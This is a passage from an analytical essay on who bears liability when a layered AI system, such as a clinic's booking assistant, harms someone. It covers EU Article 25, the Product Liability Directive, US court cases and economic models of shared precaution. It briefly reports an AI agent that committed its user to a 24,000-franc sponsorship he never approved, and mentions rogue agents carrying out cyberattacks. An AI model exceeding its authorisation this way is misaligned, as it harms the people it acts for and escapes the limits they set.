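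Each regulator also sees only part of the chain. The AI Office supervises general-purpose models and, with some exceptions, the systems that a model's developer or another company in its group builds on that model. A different company made the clinic's assistant, so a national authority would normally supervise the assistant and the AI Office would supervise the underlying model.

### Directly, or along the chain?

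Schnurr compares two ways of getting information to the provider of a high-risk system. Each supplier could answer the provider directly, or each company could deal only with its own suppliers and pass on what it learns. Schnurr concedes that the wording of Article 25 points towards direct exchange, but prefers the second approach for practical reasons. A provider may not know who its suppliers' suppliers are. An AI agent may call a web search service during a task, and the search company will not know that a high-risk system is using it. A popular supplier could also receive many speculative requests.

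Schnurr would go further and apply the duty only to suppliers that have a direct contract with the provider concerning the high-risk system. In the clinic's chain, that would cover the host and perhaps the fine-tuner, but not the base model developer. What information the developer passed on would depend on its contract with the fine-tuner, which may be only a licence if the fine-tuner downloaded the weights. The paper appeared in June 2026, before the final amendments. Apple, Booking.com and Microsoft gave support or input to the series it belongs to, though the views are Schnurr's own.

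There is a good case against limiting this duty to companies that contract directly with the provider. Article 25 covers third parties whose products "are used or integrated" in a high-risk system and does not require them to deal with the provider directly. The July amendments also added AI models by name to the list of products covered. Under a direct-contract rule, a developer could avoid the duty by selling only through resellers. If one company in the chain refused to cooperate or went bankrupt, the provider would also be cut off from every company upstream of that one.

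The chain is also slow. Say the software company asks the host, the host asks the fine-tuner, and the fine-tuner asks the base model developer. If each request and each reply takes three days, the software company gets its answer on day 18. The provider's report was due by day 15, so it would go in without the developer's information.

Schnurr suggests that the more an input influences a system's risks, the more information about it a provider should be entitled to request. This works for routine paperwork, but it is circular after an accident, because the provider is asking in order to find out how much influence the base model had.

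A compromise would leave routine documentation to direct contracts, but require any supplier to preserve its records and answer questions once a provider or regulator tells it about a serious incident. The search company would then have no obligations until someone told it about a problem. Schnurr allows for something like this, accepting that voluntary cooperation may fail when it matters most and that contracts may need a backstop. The paper proposes that suppliers disclose secrets they won't show a customer to a regulator or a trusted third party, though Article 25 gives neither arrangement its own legal basis.

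### What American states require

The United States has no general federal equivalent of Article 25. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires the largest developers to publish their safety frameworks and to report "critical safety incidents" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days. If there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours. The law covers disasters, such as a loss of control over a model that injures someone, so a missing warning about chest pain would not normally qualify. The reports also go to the state, not to the companies that use the model.

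Another California law, AB 2013, requires developers of generative AI to publish a summary of their training data. A company that fine-tunes a model can count as a developer regardless of how much computing power it uses, so the clinic's fine-tuner might have to disclose more in California than in the EU.

Colorado came closest to making companies warn each other. Its 2024 AI law required developers of high-risk systems to give deployers information about training data, limitations and evaluations. A developer that learned its system had probably caused discrimination had 90 days to tell the attorney general and every deployer it knew of. But legislators postponed the law's start date from February to June 2026, then moved to replace it with a narrower law starting in January 2027, so the 2024 text can no longer be relied on to show what companies in Colorado must do.

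### What companies tell their investors

Companies registered with the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) must also disclose risks that a reasonable investor would consider important, and they can be liable for misleading statements. *Whose Risks Count?* (Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues, November 2026) tested how well these disclosures match the harm AI systems have done. It covered 9,001 incidents from three public databases and 18,229 filings from 328 companies that had provided or deployed the systems involved. Two Claude models sorted the incidents and the companies' warnings into 24 types of risk, and people checked samples of the work.

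The researchers had filings from before and after 1,901 incidents. In 950 of these, or half, the company disclosed that type of risk neither before nor after. In 845 it disclosed the risk both times, in 99 only afterwards, and in 7 only beforehand. For 33 percent of system failures, such as crashes and false answers, companies disclosed the risk neither time, compared with 98 percent of harms to society, such as disinformation.

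Companies reported the incident itself in an SEC filing in only 33 cases, or 1.7 percent. This figure excludes failures that a company explained only on its blog or in messages to customers.

Even a vague warning passed the test. Microsoft's statement that "AI algorithms may be flawed" counted as disclosing the risk of its Bing chatbot making things up. The share of undisclosed incidents fell from 68 percent in 2022 to 26 percent in the first half of 2026, but companies seem to have been responding to the general alarm after ChatGPT's release more than to their own incidents. Of the 972 times a company began to disclose a type of risk, only 6 percent came within a year of an incident of that type at the same company.

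Companies had disclosed the risk beforehand in 58 percent of incidents where they provided the system, but in 24 percent of those where they only deployed it. Allmendinger and colleagues suggest that deployers may rely on general warnings about defective products, which can miss risks particular to AI, and that providers can change a system without telling deployers.

The main results leave out companies that supplied only a component, such as the model inside another firm's product. Including them added just 53 incidents and left the undisclosed share almost unchanged, at 50.1 percent. The small number is poor evidence that upstream faults are rare, because the researchers worked from incident records and news articles, which often omit whose model a product uses. They also had to exclude private companies, and OpenAI alone had more incidents than any SEC-registered company except Alphabet.

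Investors may find such filings useful, but a company building on a model will not. The clinic's supplier, for example, cannot work out what to test from a warning that AI may be flawed.

### Proposals for sharing reports of flaws

A flaw in a base model can affect every product built on it, but each product's maker sees only the failures in its own product. *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (Longpre and colleagues, 2025) proposes a standard form for reporting flaws, legal protection for outsiders who look for them in good faith, and a coordination centre that would pass each report to all the companies it might concern. Schnurr proposes an industry hub for AI incidents, like those in aviation and cybersecurity, and wants information to go upstream too, so that a supplier hears about failures in other products that use its model. Allmendinger and colleagues mention a proposal that companies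 report AI incidents on Form 8-K, which US companies use to announce important events between their regular filings.

A hub would need to know which products share a model. A report about a talking bear helps the maker of a talking rabbit only if someone can confirm that both toys run on the same version of the same model, and some sellers don't know or won't say. If every report included a file hash or an exact model version, the hub could match reports without publishing who supplies whom. For closed models, the hub would have to get that information from the developer or the host.

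The hub would also have to decide whom to tell first, since publishing a flaw before anyone has dealt with it helps attackers. Suppliers of ordinary software usually get some time to prepare a patch. But removing a flaw from a base model may take months of retraining, and the retrained model may behave differently in every product that uses it. Until the flaw is removed, it may be most useful to send downstream companies a description of the inputs that trigger the failure, so that each can write a filter for its own product.

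## Who pays under present law when the cause is uncertain?

Suppose the clinic's patient waited for her Thursday appointment and had a heart attack on Wednesday night that permanently weakened her heart. Incident reports would not compensate her. To recover anything in court, she would normally have to prove that a company was careless or its product was defective, that she suffered damage, and that the carelessness or defect caused it. Most legal systems apply strict liability to defective products, so a manufacturer can't avoid liability by showing that it took care.

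Causation is hard to prove here. An ambulance on the evening she wrote might not have saved the heart muscle. She may also have to show whose work was defective, and each company can blame another with some justification.

### What a failure rate can prove

American courts generally ask whether the harm would, more likely than not, have been avoided without the defendant's contribution. Controlled replay can sometimes answer the technical half of that. If the assistant fails at rate *r*₁ with a company's layer in place and at rate *r*₀ without it, the probability that a given failure needed that layer is at least

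1 − *r*₀/*r*₁

Suppose this time that the base model and the fine-tuning caused the failure together and that the prompt made no difference. The finished model leaves out the ambulance in 24 percent of replays. The base model alone does so in 2 percent, and another developer's model with the same fine-tuning does so in 3 percent. At least 92 percent of the failures therefore would not have happened without the fine-tuning, and at least 87.5 percent would not have happened without this base model, so both companies' work passes the test.

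The test is much harder for the patient to meet when a layer raises a failure rate that was already high. If the base model alone had failed in 15 percent of replays, the formula would give only 37.5 percent for the fine-tuning. Neither she nor any other patient could show that the failure in her case probably would not have happened without the fine-tuning, even though it added 9 of every 24 failures.

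Proving cause isn't enough to establish liability either. A base model that fails in 2 percent of replays may be as safe as any other on the market, in which case it contributed to the injury without being defective.

### The EU's new Product Liability Directive

Much of this changes in the European Union on 9 December 2026, under *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024). It replaces a 1985 directive under which lawyers disputed whether software was a product. The new definition of a product explicitly includes software, and a component can be intangible.

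The new directive applies to products placed on the market or put into service after 8 December 2026. The original wording was "after 9 December", the date given in the European Parliament's *Liability for defective products*. Since the old directive covers only products from before 9 December, neither would have covered a product launched on that day. A correction in May 2026 fixed this. Older products stay under the old rules, which would normally include an assistant already on sale in November 2026. Courts may have to decide when an updated assistant counts as a new product.

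A directive also needs national laws to carry it out. Germany passed its law on 8 October and published it on 27 October, according to *Neue Produkthaftung* (Januschewsky, 2026), a blog post by an Austrian software developer. Austria had only a ministry's draft, and its parliament's website still showed no government bill on 4 December. Until Austria acts, a patient there can't rely on the directive directly against a private company, though courts must read existing law in line with it as far as they can.

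#### Which losses count

The new rules cover death, physical injury and medically recognised psychological harm. They also cover damage to property other than the product itself, unless the property was used only for work, and the loss of data, unless the data was used for work. Januschewsky notes that the rules remove the old €500 deductible for property damage.

A family could therefore claim compensation under these rules if an agent wiped its photographs, but the clinic could not if an agent wiped its appointment book. A job applicant whom a hiring tool wrongly rejects has no claim under the directive, because lost salary counts only when it results from an injury or other covered damage. A child who hears a talking bear describe sexual practices has a claim only if the conversation causes a recognised psychological injury.

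#### Which companies are liable

The manufacturer of a defective product is liable, and so is the manufacturer of a defective component that made the product defective. The product's manufacturer is also liable for components that it built in or allowed others to build in. The application deployer therefore can't avoid liability to the patient by blaming the fine-tuned model.

A host may also be liable. The directive treats a digital service as a component if the product can't perform one of its functions without that service, and the computers that run the clinic's model seem to fit that definition.

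If the manufacturer is outside the EU, the patient can also claim against the importer or the manufacturer's authorised representative. If no liable company in the EU can be identified, she can ask a distributor to name one or to name its own supplier. The distributor becomes liable if it does neither within a month. The same rule can apply to online marketplaces, which would matter to a parent who bought a talking bear from an unknown seller.

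A company that substantially modifies a product outside the original manufacturer's control also becomes a manufacturer. Product-safety law may set the threshold for a substantial modification. If it does not, the change must alter the product's performance, purpose or type in a way the original manufacturer did not foresee in its risk assessment, and must create a new hazard or raise the risk.

This is hard to apply to fine-tuning, because the definition of "manufacturer's control" includes changes the manufacturer authorises or consents to. A developer that sells fine-tuning on its own servers has clearly consented, and one that publishes weights under a licence allowing changes arguably has too. On that reading, the fine-tuner would not have modified the model outside the developer's control, but it would probably still be liable as the manufacturer of the booking model, which it developed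 and sold.

#### Free models

The directive excludes free and open-source software developed or supplied outside a commercial activity, so it doesn't cover a student who publishes a model as a hobby. The exclusion may not apply to Alibaba, which gives away Qwen's weights but sells cloud services, because the directive expressly allows for a commercial supply to be free of charge. Januschewsky doubts that a free tool on a company's website would qualify for the exclusion. A court would also have to decide whether a model counts as open-source if its training data is secret.

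If the exclusion does apply, the patient can still sue the company that built the model into its product. That company then cannot recover from anyone upstream under the directive.

### Evidence and presumptions

The patient doesn't have the system prompt, the fine-tuning data or the model. If she presents enough facts to make her claim plausible, the court must order the defendant to disclose the relevant evidence it has. The order must be proportionate, and the court can keep trade secrets confidential. It can also require the defendant to present the evidence in an understandable form, which would help a patient who receives server logs. The defendant can ask for her evidence too.

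This right has two limits. It applies only to defendants, so getting evidence from a host she has not sued depends on other national rules. And a company can't disclose a log it deleted months earlier.

The patient still has to prove defect, damage and causation, but in some situations the court must presume part of her case unless the defendant disproves it:

| What has happened | What the court presumes |
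|---|---|
| The defendant fails to disclose evidence as ordered | The product is defective |
| The product breaks a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent this kind of damage | The product is defective |
| An obvious malfunction in ordinary use caused the damage | The product is defective |
| The product is defective and the damage is typical of such a defect | The defect caused the damage |
| Proof is excessively difficult despite disclosure, and the patient shows that a defect or causal link is likely | The defect, the causal link or both |

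The last row matters most for AI because it allows for technical and scientific complexity. The directive eases the burden of proof because manufacturers "have expert knowledge and are better informed than the injured person", as quoted in the National Law Review. The chain as a whole does know more than the patient, but this is less true of each company in it. An application deployer may have to rebut a presumption about a base model that it can't examine.

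Nobody yet knows how much evidence makes a defect "likely". If the word means more probable than not, the patient with the 37.5 percent figure gains little, but she might win if courts read it more generously when proof can't be obtained. *Neues Produkthaftungsrecht*, by Nicolas (2026), expects the first judgments to settle when a software fault leads to compensation.

In 2015 the EU's Court of Justice held that a pacemaker could count as defective if it belonged to a group with an abnormally high failure rate, without proof that the device itself was faulty. Two years later it let national courts infer a vaccine's defect and its causal role from serious, specific and consistent evidence, even without scientific consensus. Mondaq's *Defective by design* treats the vaccine ruling as a forerunner of the new presumptions. The pacemaker ruling may be just as useful to our patient, because a replay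 also measures how often a whole group of outputs fails. But a failing pacemaker can kill its owner without warning, so a court might require more proof before extending the rule to a booking assistant.

### Applying the directive to the clinic

If the same failure happened in January 2027, with an assistant that went on sale in Germany that month, and the patient lost €600,000, the patient's simplest claim would be against the application deployer.

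| Company | Why it might be liable | Its best answer |
|---|---|---|
| Application deployer | Made the assistant and built in the model | A booking assistant doesn't have to give medical warnings |
| Fine-tuner | Made the booking model | The deployer's design made a sound component unsafe |
| Base model developer | Made the underlying model | The model is safe alone, so it isn't defective |
| Hosting provider | Supplied a service the assistant needs | It ran the right file correctly |

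The deployer's answer looks weak to me under the directive's own test. A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect, and the court must consider foreseeable use and the needs of the intended users. People who book medical appointments are often ill, and some will mention chest pain.

The medical question of whether the delay caused her injury remains. Because the assistant failed to send her to hospital and she suffered the kind of injury that delay typically causes, the court should presume that the defect caused it. The deployer could rebut this presumption with evidence that the damage was already irreversible when she wrote.

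She can win against the deployer without proving which layer failed. If she also sues the two model companies, she must prove that their components were defective, with the help of a presumption where one applies. The developer would point to its 2 percent failure rate. She could reply that the directive takes into account the foreseeable effects of other products used with this one, and that a developer offering a model for fine-tuning can foresee fine-tuning. Her reply still wouldn't settle how well the model should withstand fine-tuning.

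The developer might also argue that nobody could have discovered the problem. The company's own ignorance isn't enough for this defence, which depends on the objective state of scientific knowledge, including while the manufacturer controls the product. Published experiments showing that narrow fine-tuning can have broad effects make the defence harder to sustain in 2027. Countries may keep existing laws that exclude the defence, and may exclude it for particular kinds of product.

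A fine-tuner that the court treats as a modifier escapes liability if the defect relates to a part of the model it did not affect, but training that changes all the weights leaves no part obviously unaffected. LoRA keeps the original weights fixed, but the failure arises only when they run together with the added weights.

Companies liable for the same damage can be jointly and severally liable, so the patient may collect the whole €600,000 from any of them. Neither a contract nor a third party's contribution to the accident can reduce what they owe her, but her own fault can. The company that pays may then seek shares from the others under national law. The directive contains no formula for those shares, and the clinic's earlier replays supported several ways of dividing them.

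She has three years to sue from the time she knew, or should have known, of the damage, the defect and the identity of a liable company. The identity requirement helps her when she can't tell whose model a product uses. Her right to sue normally expires ten years after the product went on the market, or 25 if an injury took a long time to appear.

### The directive that the Commission withdrew

In 2022, the Commission had also proposed the AI Liability Directive, for claims based on fault. It would have let courts order disclosure about high-risk AI systems and, under certain conditions, presume a causal link between a company's fault and what its system did. Claims could have covered losses that product liability leaves out, such as those from a discriminatory rejection, if national law compensated them. The Commission announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal and formally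 did so on 6 October 2025, according to *Responsabilité des systèmes d'intelligence artificielle défectueux* (Touati, Stoliarchuk and colleagues, 2026).

A year later the European Parliament debated whether to bring it back. *Von der Leyen’s centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the debate, on 22 October 2026, split the parties that support the Commission's president. The Socialist Alex Agius Saliba called the withdrawal a big mistake. Kim van Sparrentak, a Green, said nobody calls an exploding phone charger innovative, and wanted a law that also covers testing and development. Arba Kokalari, of the centre-right, replied that the AI Act already gives Europe a full rulebook, parts of which are not yet in force, and that more regulation was the wrong course.

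Kokalari has a point about timing, since the new product rules did not yet apply either and no court had tested them. But the AI Act mostly sets duties that regulators enforce and gives an injured person no right to damages, so the two sides were partly arguing about different things. *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?* (Jahangir, 2026) includes an interview from that month with Brando Benifei, a Socialist member who also wants a renewed European approach to the gaps the withdrawal left.

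### Google and the component-supplier doctrine

American product liability is mainly state law. Many courts follow some version of the component-supplier doctrine, which the American Law Institute set out in its *Restatement (Third) of Torts*. Under this doctrine, a company that sells a defective component is liable for the harm the defect causes. A company that sells a sound component is liable only if it substantially participated in integrating the component into a product, the integration made the product defective, and that defect caused the harm. Otherwise, the maker of a sound switch doesn't have to inspect every machine its customers build.

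*Garcia v. Character Technologies* tested this doctrine on a language model. Megan Garcia's 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer, died by suicide in February 2024 after months of talking to characters on the Character.AI app. Garcia sued the app's maker, its two founders and Google, where the founders had worked on the technology.

On 21 May 2025 Judge Anne Conway let most of the case proceed. Law360's *Google, Character.AI Can't Escape Suit Over Teen's Suicide* (2025) reports that she treated the app as a product for claims about its defects rather than the ideas it expressed. The claim against Google as a component manufacturer also survived. Garcia alleged that Google had invented and first built the underlying model, helped integrate it into the app, and supplied cloud computing. Google replied that it was entirely separate from Character.AI and had not created, designed or managed the app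 or any component of it.

At this stage a judge assumes the plaintiff's allegations are true, so the ruling did not establish that Google had done any of this. *AI-Based Technologies and Products Liability Law* (McWaters and Stubblefield, 2026) records that Conway refused in July 2025 to certify the decision for an early appeal. In January 2026 the companies agreed in principle to settle with Garcia and other families. They did not publish the terms, and no jury decided whether Google was a component manufacturer.

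*Addiction Lawsuit Against Character AI Can Proceed*, on Eric Goldman's blog, warns that the court's reasoning could make any developer strictly liable for any product built on its model, which could push developers to sell only their own products. The ruling didn't have to reach that far, because Garcia alleged close involvement, and a developer that sells API access to thousands of strangers participates much less in what they build. But if the model itself is defective, the developer can be liable under the first branch of the doctrine without participating.

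The ruling also addressed what Google knew. Garcia alleged that Google had decided in 2021 not to release the model after employees worried that users would read too much into its words. Conway found that this allegation could support an inference that Google knew Character.AI was distributing a defective product. According to the blog post, evidence of later safety work might have defeated that inference. Still, the ruling shows that an internal warning can help a plaintiff pursue a claim against an upstream company.

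Courts have since received more such claims. McWaters and Stubblefield, who work for a law firm that defends companies, list wrongful-death suits against OpenAI and Google, and a February 2026 California order that grouped cases under the name "ChatGPT Product Liability Cases". In those suits, the company that trained the model also ran the chatbot, so they may settle what counts as a defect but not how to treat a chain of separate firms.

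### When the downstream company runs out of money

A judgment is worth little if the company that owes the money can't pay it. A small company that deploys an application may own little besides its software and its users' data, while the developer of the model it uses may be very rich.

American bankruptcy law normally halts lawsuits against the bankrupt company, and injured people without a completed settlement usually rank behind secured lenders for payment. The injured people can generally keep suing other defendants, which makes a claim against a solvent supplier much more valuable.

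When one liable company is bankrupt, how much a family can collect from another depends on the state. Florida, where Garcia sued, has abolished joint and several liability for most such cases. Suppose a jury there awarded a family $10 million and assigned 90 percent of the fault to a bankrupt app maker and 10 percent to its model supplier. The supplier would owe $1 million, and the family might never collect most of the rest. If both companies were liable under the EU directive, the supplier could have to pay the full amount. The directive also lets countries use compensation schemes when the liable companies are insolvent, but doesn't require them to create any.

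The records also need protection in a bankruptcy, where users' chats may be among the assets for sale. The same chats may be private, valuable to a buyer and necessary to someone's lawsuit.

### Claims that don't depend on a defective product

The rejected job applicant, whom the EU product rules don't cover, may do better under American discrimination law. Derek Mobley sued Workday, whose software many employers use to screen applicants, after more than a hundred rejections. He alleged its tools discriminated by race, age and disability. Workday argued that employers made the decisions. In July 2024 Judge Rita Lin let Mobley proceed with the claim that Workday acted as the employers' agent, because the employers had allegedly delegated part of the hiring decision to its software. In May 2025 she gave preliminary approval for other applicants aged 40 and over to join his age claim.

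Neither ruling found that Workday had discriminated. The rulings matter for layered systems because a disparate impact claim, which alleges that a neutral practice harms one group more than others, rests largely on outcomes. The applicants must connect the disparity to the screening, but they don't have to trace it to particular weights or training examples. Statistics across many applicants are therefore more useful than a full explanation of one rejection.

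California's AB 316, in force since January 2026, bars a defendant that developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing in its defense that the AI caused the harm autonomously. The defendant can still dispute causation and foreseeability, and argue that another company was at fault. For example, the company that fine-tuned the clinic's model could still blame the base model developer's training.

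Law360's *Senate Panel Seeks To Hold AI Giants Liable For Rogue Hacks* reports that in autumn 2026 several senators from both parties called for civil and criminal liability for the makers and users of advanced models. They wanted to give companies more reason to prevent harms such as cyberattacks by rogue agents. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had suggested a liability framework for companies whose models can carry out cyberattacks on their own, Stanciuc writes. Rules written for attacks and misuse would be a poor fit for the clinic's case, because nobody there attacked or misused anything.

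### How contracts move the loss

A court first decides who must pay the patient. Contracts then affect which company ends up bearing the cost. In an indemnity, one company promises to cover certain losses that another company suffers. A liability cap limits how much one company can recover from the other, often to the fees paid over the previous year.

In one version of the German example, the application deployer has paid the whole €600,000 loss, and a court later sets the fair shares at 40 percent each for the developer and fine-tuner and 20 percent, or €120,000, for the deployer. But the deployer's contract has an enforceable cap of €50,000 on claims against the fine-tuner. The deployer therefore bears €310,000 of the loss if it recovers the developer's full share of €240,000, and €550,000 if it recovers nothing from the developer.

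A deployer that compensates a patient could easily recover nothing from the developer. The directive's disclosure rights and presumptions are for people claiming compensation for their own damage, and a company seeking contribution may not be able to use them unless national law lets it exercise the patient's rights. The deployer could lose to the patient because of a presumption, then fail against the developer because it has to prove the same defect without that presumption.

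European Union law lets a manufacturer agree to waive its right of recourse against the maker of a defective software component, if that maker was a small or very small enterprise when it put the component on the market. A small fine-tuning company could insist on such a clause, which would leave a larger deployer to pay the compensation without changing the patient's rights.

An indemnity can protect either the developer or its customer. Large developers have promised to protect business customers against certain copyright claims, but those promises don't help a clinic facing an injury claim. A developer's terms may also require the customer to cover claims arising from the customer's own product. If a patient then wins against the developer, the customer could have to pay, even if the developer's model was partly at fault.

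On 13 October 2026, JPMorgan Chase warned that customers who give an AI agent their login details would bear any resulting losses, according to ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026). If the agent pays €8,000 instead of €80, nobody is injured and no data is necessarily lost, so the Product Liability Directive doesn't help. The customer has to rely on banking and consumer law or on the contract with the agent's seller, and that contract may also put the loss on the customer.

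## Should liability follow what each company can see?

Liability should follow what each company can see, as long as that includes what the company could have seen with reasonable effort. If only actual knowledge counted, a company could avoid liability by not looking. People who say that liability should follow knowledge may mean any of three rules.

A could-see rule makes a company liable if it had the information to recognise the fault before anyone was hurt. The clinic's fine-tuner had the receptionists' messages on its own disks and could have noticed that none of them sent a patient to hospital.

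A should-have-looked rule also covers a company that lacked the information but could have obtained it with reasonable effort. The application deployer may never have seen its assistant mishandle an emergency, but a tester could have checked in an afternoon by sending it a few messages about chest pain.

Under a records rule, a company that holds the relevant records, or should hold them, must prove after a harm that it took care. If it can't prove this, it has to pay for the harm.

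Under any of these rules, the company must also have been able to do something about the fault. The consumer group PIRG saw Kumma the teddy bear tell testers where to find knives, but nobody would make PIRG pay for a child's injury. Conversely, the clinic's supplier could have sent every message about chest pain to a nurse without knowing which layer was unreliable.

### Finding the cheapest precaution

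The economic case for tying liability to knowledge dates from the 1970s. *Toward a Test for Strict Liability in Torts* (Hirschoff and Calabresi, 1972) proposed holding liable the party best placed to compare the cost of accidents with the cost of avoiding them, and to act on that comparison. The court only has to decide who should have made the comparison, rather than make it itself. A company that can't find out about a risk is poorly placed to make it.

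*Strict Liability versus Negligence* (Shavell, 1980) explains why a market may fail to reward care that buyers can't see. Suppose diners know how often restaurants in general cause food poisoning, but can't tell a clean kitchen from a dirty one. A restaurant that spends more on hygiene can't charge more for its meals, so it has no reason to spend the money unless it has to compensate the people it poisons. Similarly, a software company choosing between two base models often can't tell which one was developed with more care.

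This reasoning is simplest when one party can prevent the harm. In a supply chain, the best outcome may require several companies to act. *Moral Hazard in Teams* (Holmstrom, 1982) describes the problem they then face. When people produce a joint result, each bears the full burden of their own effort but receives only part of the benefit, so each is tempted to leave the work to the others. Rasmusen (1987) summarises the theorem that follows: no contract that divides the whole output among the team's members can induce them all to make the efficient effort. An accident is also a joint result, but the companies divide a loss instead of an output.

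### An example with two companies

In this invented example, a developer and a deployer make a product that has a 10 percent chance of causing harm worth 100. Each can spend 2 on a precaution that cuts that chance by 3 percentage points. Both precautions are worth taking because each reduces expected harm by 3.

If the companies split any loss equally, a precaution saves the company that pays for it only 1.5, which is less than the precaution costs, so neither company acts. If the deployer bears the whole loss, its precaution saves it 3, so it acts, but the developer still has no reason to. A company acts only if it bears at least two thirds of the loss, so no split can make both companies act.

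Holmstrom's solution is to stop requiring the payments to add up to the loss. If each company had to pay the full 100, both would act. But they would pay 200 in total for a harm of 100, and the extra money would have to go to someone outside the chain, such as the state. The companies and the patient would also have a strong reason to settle privately and keep the accident out of court.

Better information offers another solution. The theorem assumes that only the team's total output is observable, so nothing else can affect the shares, as Border explains in *Moral hazard in teams*. *How to share it out* (2017) drops that assumption and finds that a team can divide everything it produces and still get efficient effort if the shares depend on some measure of each member's effort, such as a ranking. In a supply chain, records could provide that measure.

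Suppose that when only one of two companies has records showing it took precautions, the other bears the whole loss. If both or neither have such records, they split the loss. If records cost each company 0.25, the possible rules compare as follows.

| Rule | Companies that take the precaution | Chance of harm | Precautions + records + expected harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal shares | Neither | 10% | 0 + 0 + 10 = 10 |
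| Deployer bears the loss | Deployer | 7% | 2 + 0 + 7 = 9 |
| Records rule | Both | 4% | 4 + 0.5 + 4 = 8.5 |
| Each pays the full loss | Both | 4% | 4 + 0 + 4 = 8 |

Under the records rule, a company that takes the precaution and keeps records pays 2 for the precaution, 0.25 for records and an expected 2 in damages, or 4.25 in total. If it took the precaution but kept no records, it would bear the whole expected loss of 4, for a total of 6. If it did neither, its cost would be 7. With these numbers, doing both is each company's cheapest choice whatever the other does.

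#### Too many records

The same incentive can lead companies to keep records that aren't worth their cost. A careful company with records pays half the loss instead of all of it. This saves it an expected 2, so it would keep records costing up to 2. But compared with making the deployer alone liable, the rule saves society only 1 before the cost of records, so society is worse off if records cost more than 0.5 per company.

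The real limit is probably lower, because patients lose privacy when the logs store their messages. Lawmakers should therefore specify which records a company must keep to benefit from the rule, starting with cheap ones that reveal little about patients, such as file hashes and safety test results.

The example also assumes that courts can tell a real precaution from one that exists only on paper. *From Runtime Records to Legal Findings* (2026) warns that even a log proven to be unaltered may not establish the fact a court needs. For instance, the deployer's log might prove that its emergency test ran on 1 October but not show which messages the test included.

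Uniform pricing can also weaken the effect of liability. Shavell argues that when sellers pay for accidents, their prices rise to reflect the risk, and people buy fewer dangerous products. In a chain, the final price could include both companies' shares of the loss. But a developer that charges a clinic and a recipe app the same price per call spreads the clinic's risk over all its customers, so the price of the clinic's assistant doesn't reflect its full risk.

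### Deliberate blindness

A strict could-see rule would work badly in this example because a company without records would pay nothing. Neither company would then keep records or take the precaution, and the injured person would bear the total cost of 10.

European law already leaves companies some room to avoid holding logs. *Causal Attribution for Agentic Decisions* (2026) points out that under the AI Act, a provider has to keep only the logs under its control, and the regulator has a right to see only those. A company could therefore comply while using a service that never gives it the logs. If that service also deletes them, neither company will have any to show the regulator.

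It is hard to prove that a company chose not to know. Four of five AI companies asked PIRG's testers no substantive questions at sign-up. They may have preferred not to know the answers, or they may only have wanted sign-up to be quick. A should-have-looked rule bases liability on whether a competent company would have checked, so no one has to prove motive. Thompson's account of negligent ignorance uses the same test.

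A company may delete conversations for reasons other than avoiding liability. A hospital, for example, may insist on deletion to protect its patients. The test is whether someone in the chain still has the evidence. If the deployer keeps the text for an agreed period and the host keeps only its settings and file hashes, neither has been willfully blind, even though the host can't read the conversations.

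#### What a court should do about a missing log

In *Acting with AI*, Yao (2026) treats the log of exchanges between a person and an AI agent as the main evidence in a lawsuit. The company most likely to be liable usually holds that log, so Yao would let courts draw conclusions against the company, or shift the burden of proof to it, when the log is missing or sparse.

In one of Yao's cases, Sebastian Heyneman asked an AI agent to arrange a speaking slot, or at least some meetings, at the World Economic Forum in Davos. While he slept, the agent agreed to a sponsorship costing 24,000 Swiss francs. A complete log would show that Heyneman had authorised the approaches to the organisers but never approved the payment. It might not show whether the agent overstepped because of its base model, its fine-tuning or its system prompt. Yao's method is therefore better at separating the user's responsibility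 from the companies' than at dividing the companies' share among them.

Some gaps in logs are unintentional. *No Decision Without a Record* (2026) observes that complete records are hardest to keep when a system is under stress, which is also when accidents are likely. Tamper-proofing a log with a hash chain doesn't solve this, because if the newest entries disappear, the remaining entries still match and an inspector can't tell that anything is missing.

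In the two-company example, suppose each careful company innocently loses one record in ten. Its expected damages stay at 2, because the accidents where only its own record is missing are balanced by those where only the other company's is. But in 9 percent of accidents it would pay 100 instead of 50, which could ruin a small firm. A company should therefore be allowed to explain a missing record, for example with an outage report made at the time or another company's matching log. If the same firm loses records only when somebody has been hurt, a court should be less willing to accept its explanations.

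### The case for the application deployer

The simplest alternative is to make the application deployer pay. The deployer chose to give patients access to the model, and it knows that sick people will use a booking assistant.

Wang, Selbst and colleagues (2026), in *Distinguishing Task-Specific and General-Purpose AI in Regulation*, support part of this argument. They want regulation to focus on uses and their effects, because a general-purpose model can write children's stories in one product and draft legal documents in another, and these uses share few risks. Rules for the model itself tend to rely on features such as size and computing power, which are easy to measure but give little information about any particular harm. However, the researchers are writing about regulation, not about who should pay damages, and they also want rules to cover the whole chain of risk behind a use. One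 of the four works for Microsoft, which sells both models and applications.

Large developers would benefit from a rule that holds deployers liable first, and some of their terms already lean toward making deployers responsible, as OpenAI's do on the safety of minors.

The best economic argument for the rule is that the deployer can pay the developer to be careful. In the example, the developer's precaution costs 2 and would save a liable deployer 3. The deployer could offer 2.5 for it, and both companies would gain. Society would get both precautions for a total cost of 8, less than under the records rule.

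That bargain depends on the deployer being able to check that the developer did the work. *Mitigating Generative AI Hallucinations* (De Chiara, Manna and Singh, 2025) presents an economic model of this problem. A developer decides how much to invest in an AI system's accuracy. An operator, such as a doctor, decides whether to use the system, whether to pay to double-check its advice, and whether to follow it. Wrong advice may hurt a third party.

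When the operator is liable but can't observe the developer's investment, the developer invests nothing beyond the existing state of the technology because, like Shavell's restaurant, it can't charge more for an improvement the buyer can't see. When accuracy is public, the operator pays more for a better system, and operator liability leads both sides to behave efficiently. Whether a deployer-first rule works therefore depends on what the deployer can see upstream.

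Deployers currently can't see much. *On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment* (2026) finds that the EU's code of practice for general-purpose models largely repeats the limited disclosures the AI Act already requires, so companies that build hiring tools still lack information they need. Contracts could fill some of the gap, but a small customer who clicks to accept a developer's standard terms has little chance of negotiating access to test results.

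### When a weak safety rule backfires

*The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari, 2025) identifies another danger in putting duties only on the downstream company. In their model, a developer develops a technology to some level of safety, and a specialist company then improves it further. The two share the revenue, which rises with the safety of the finished product. A regulator can set a minimum level of safety for either company or for both.

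In the simplest version, let *u* be the safety the developer provides and *s* the safety of the finished product. If the companies share the revenue equally and have the same costs, then
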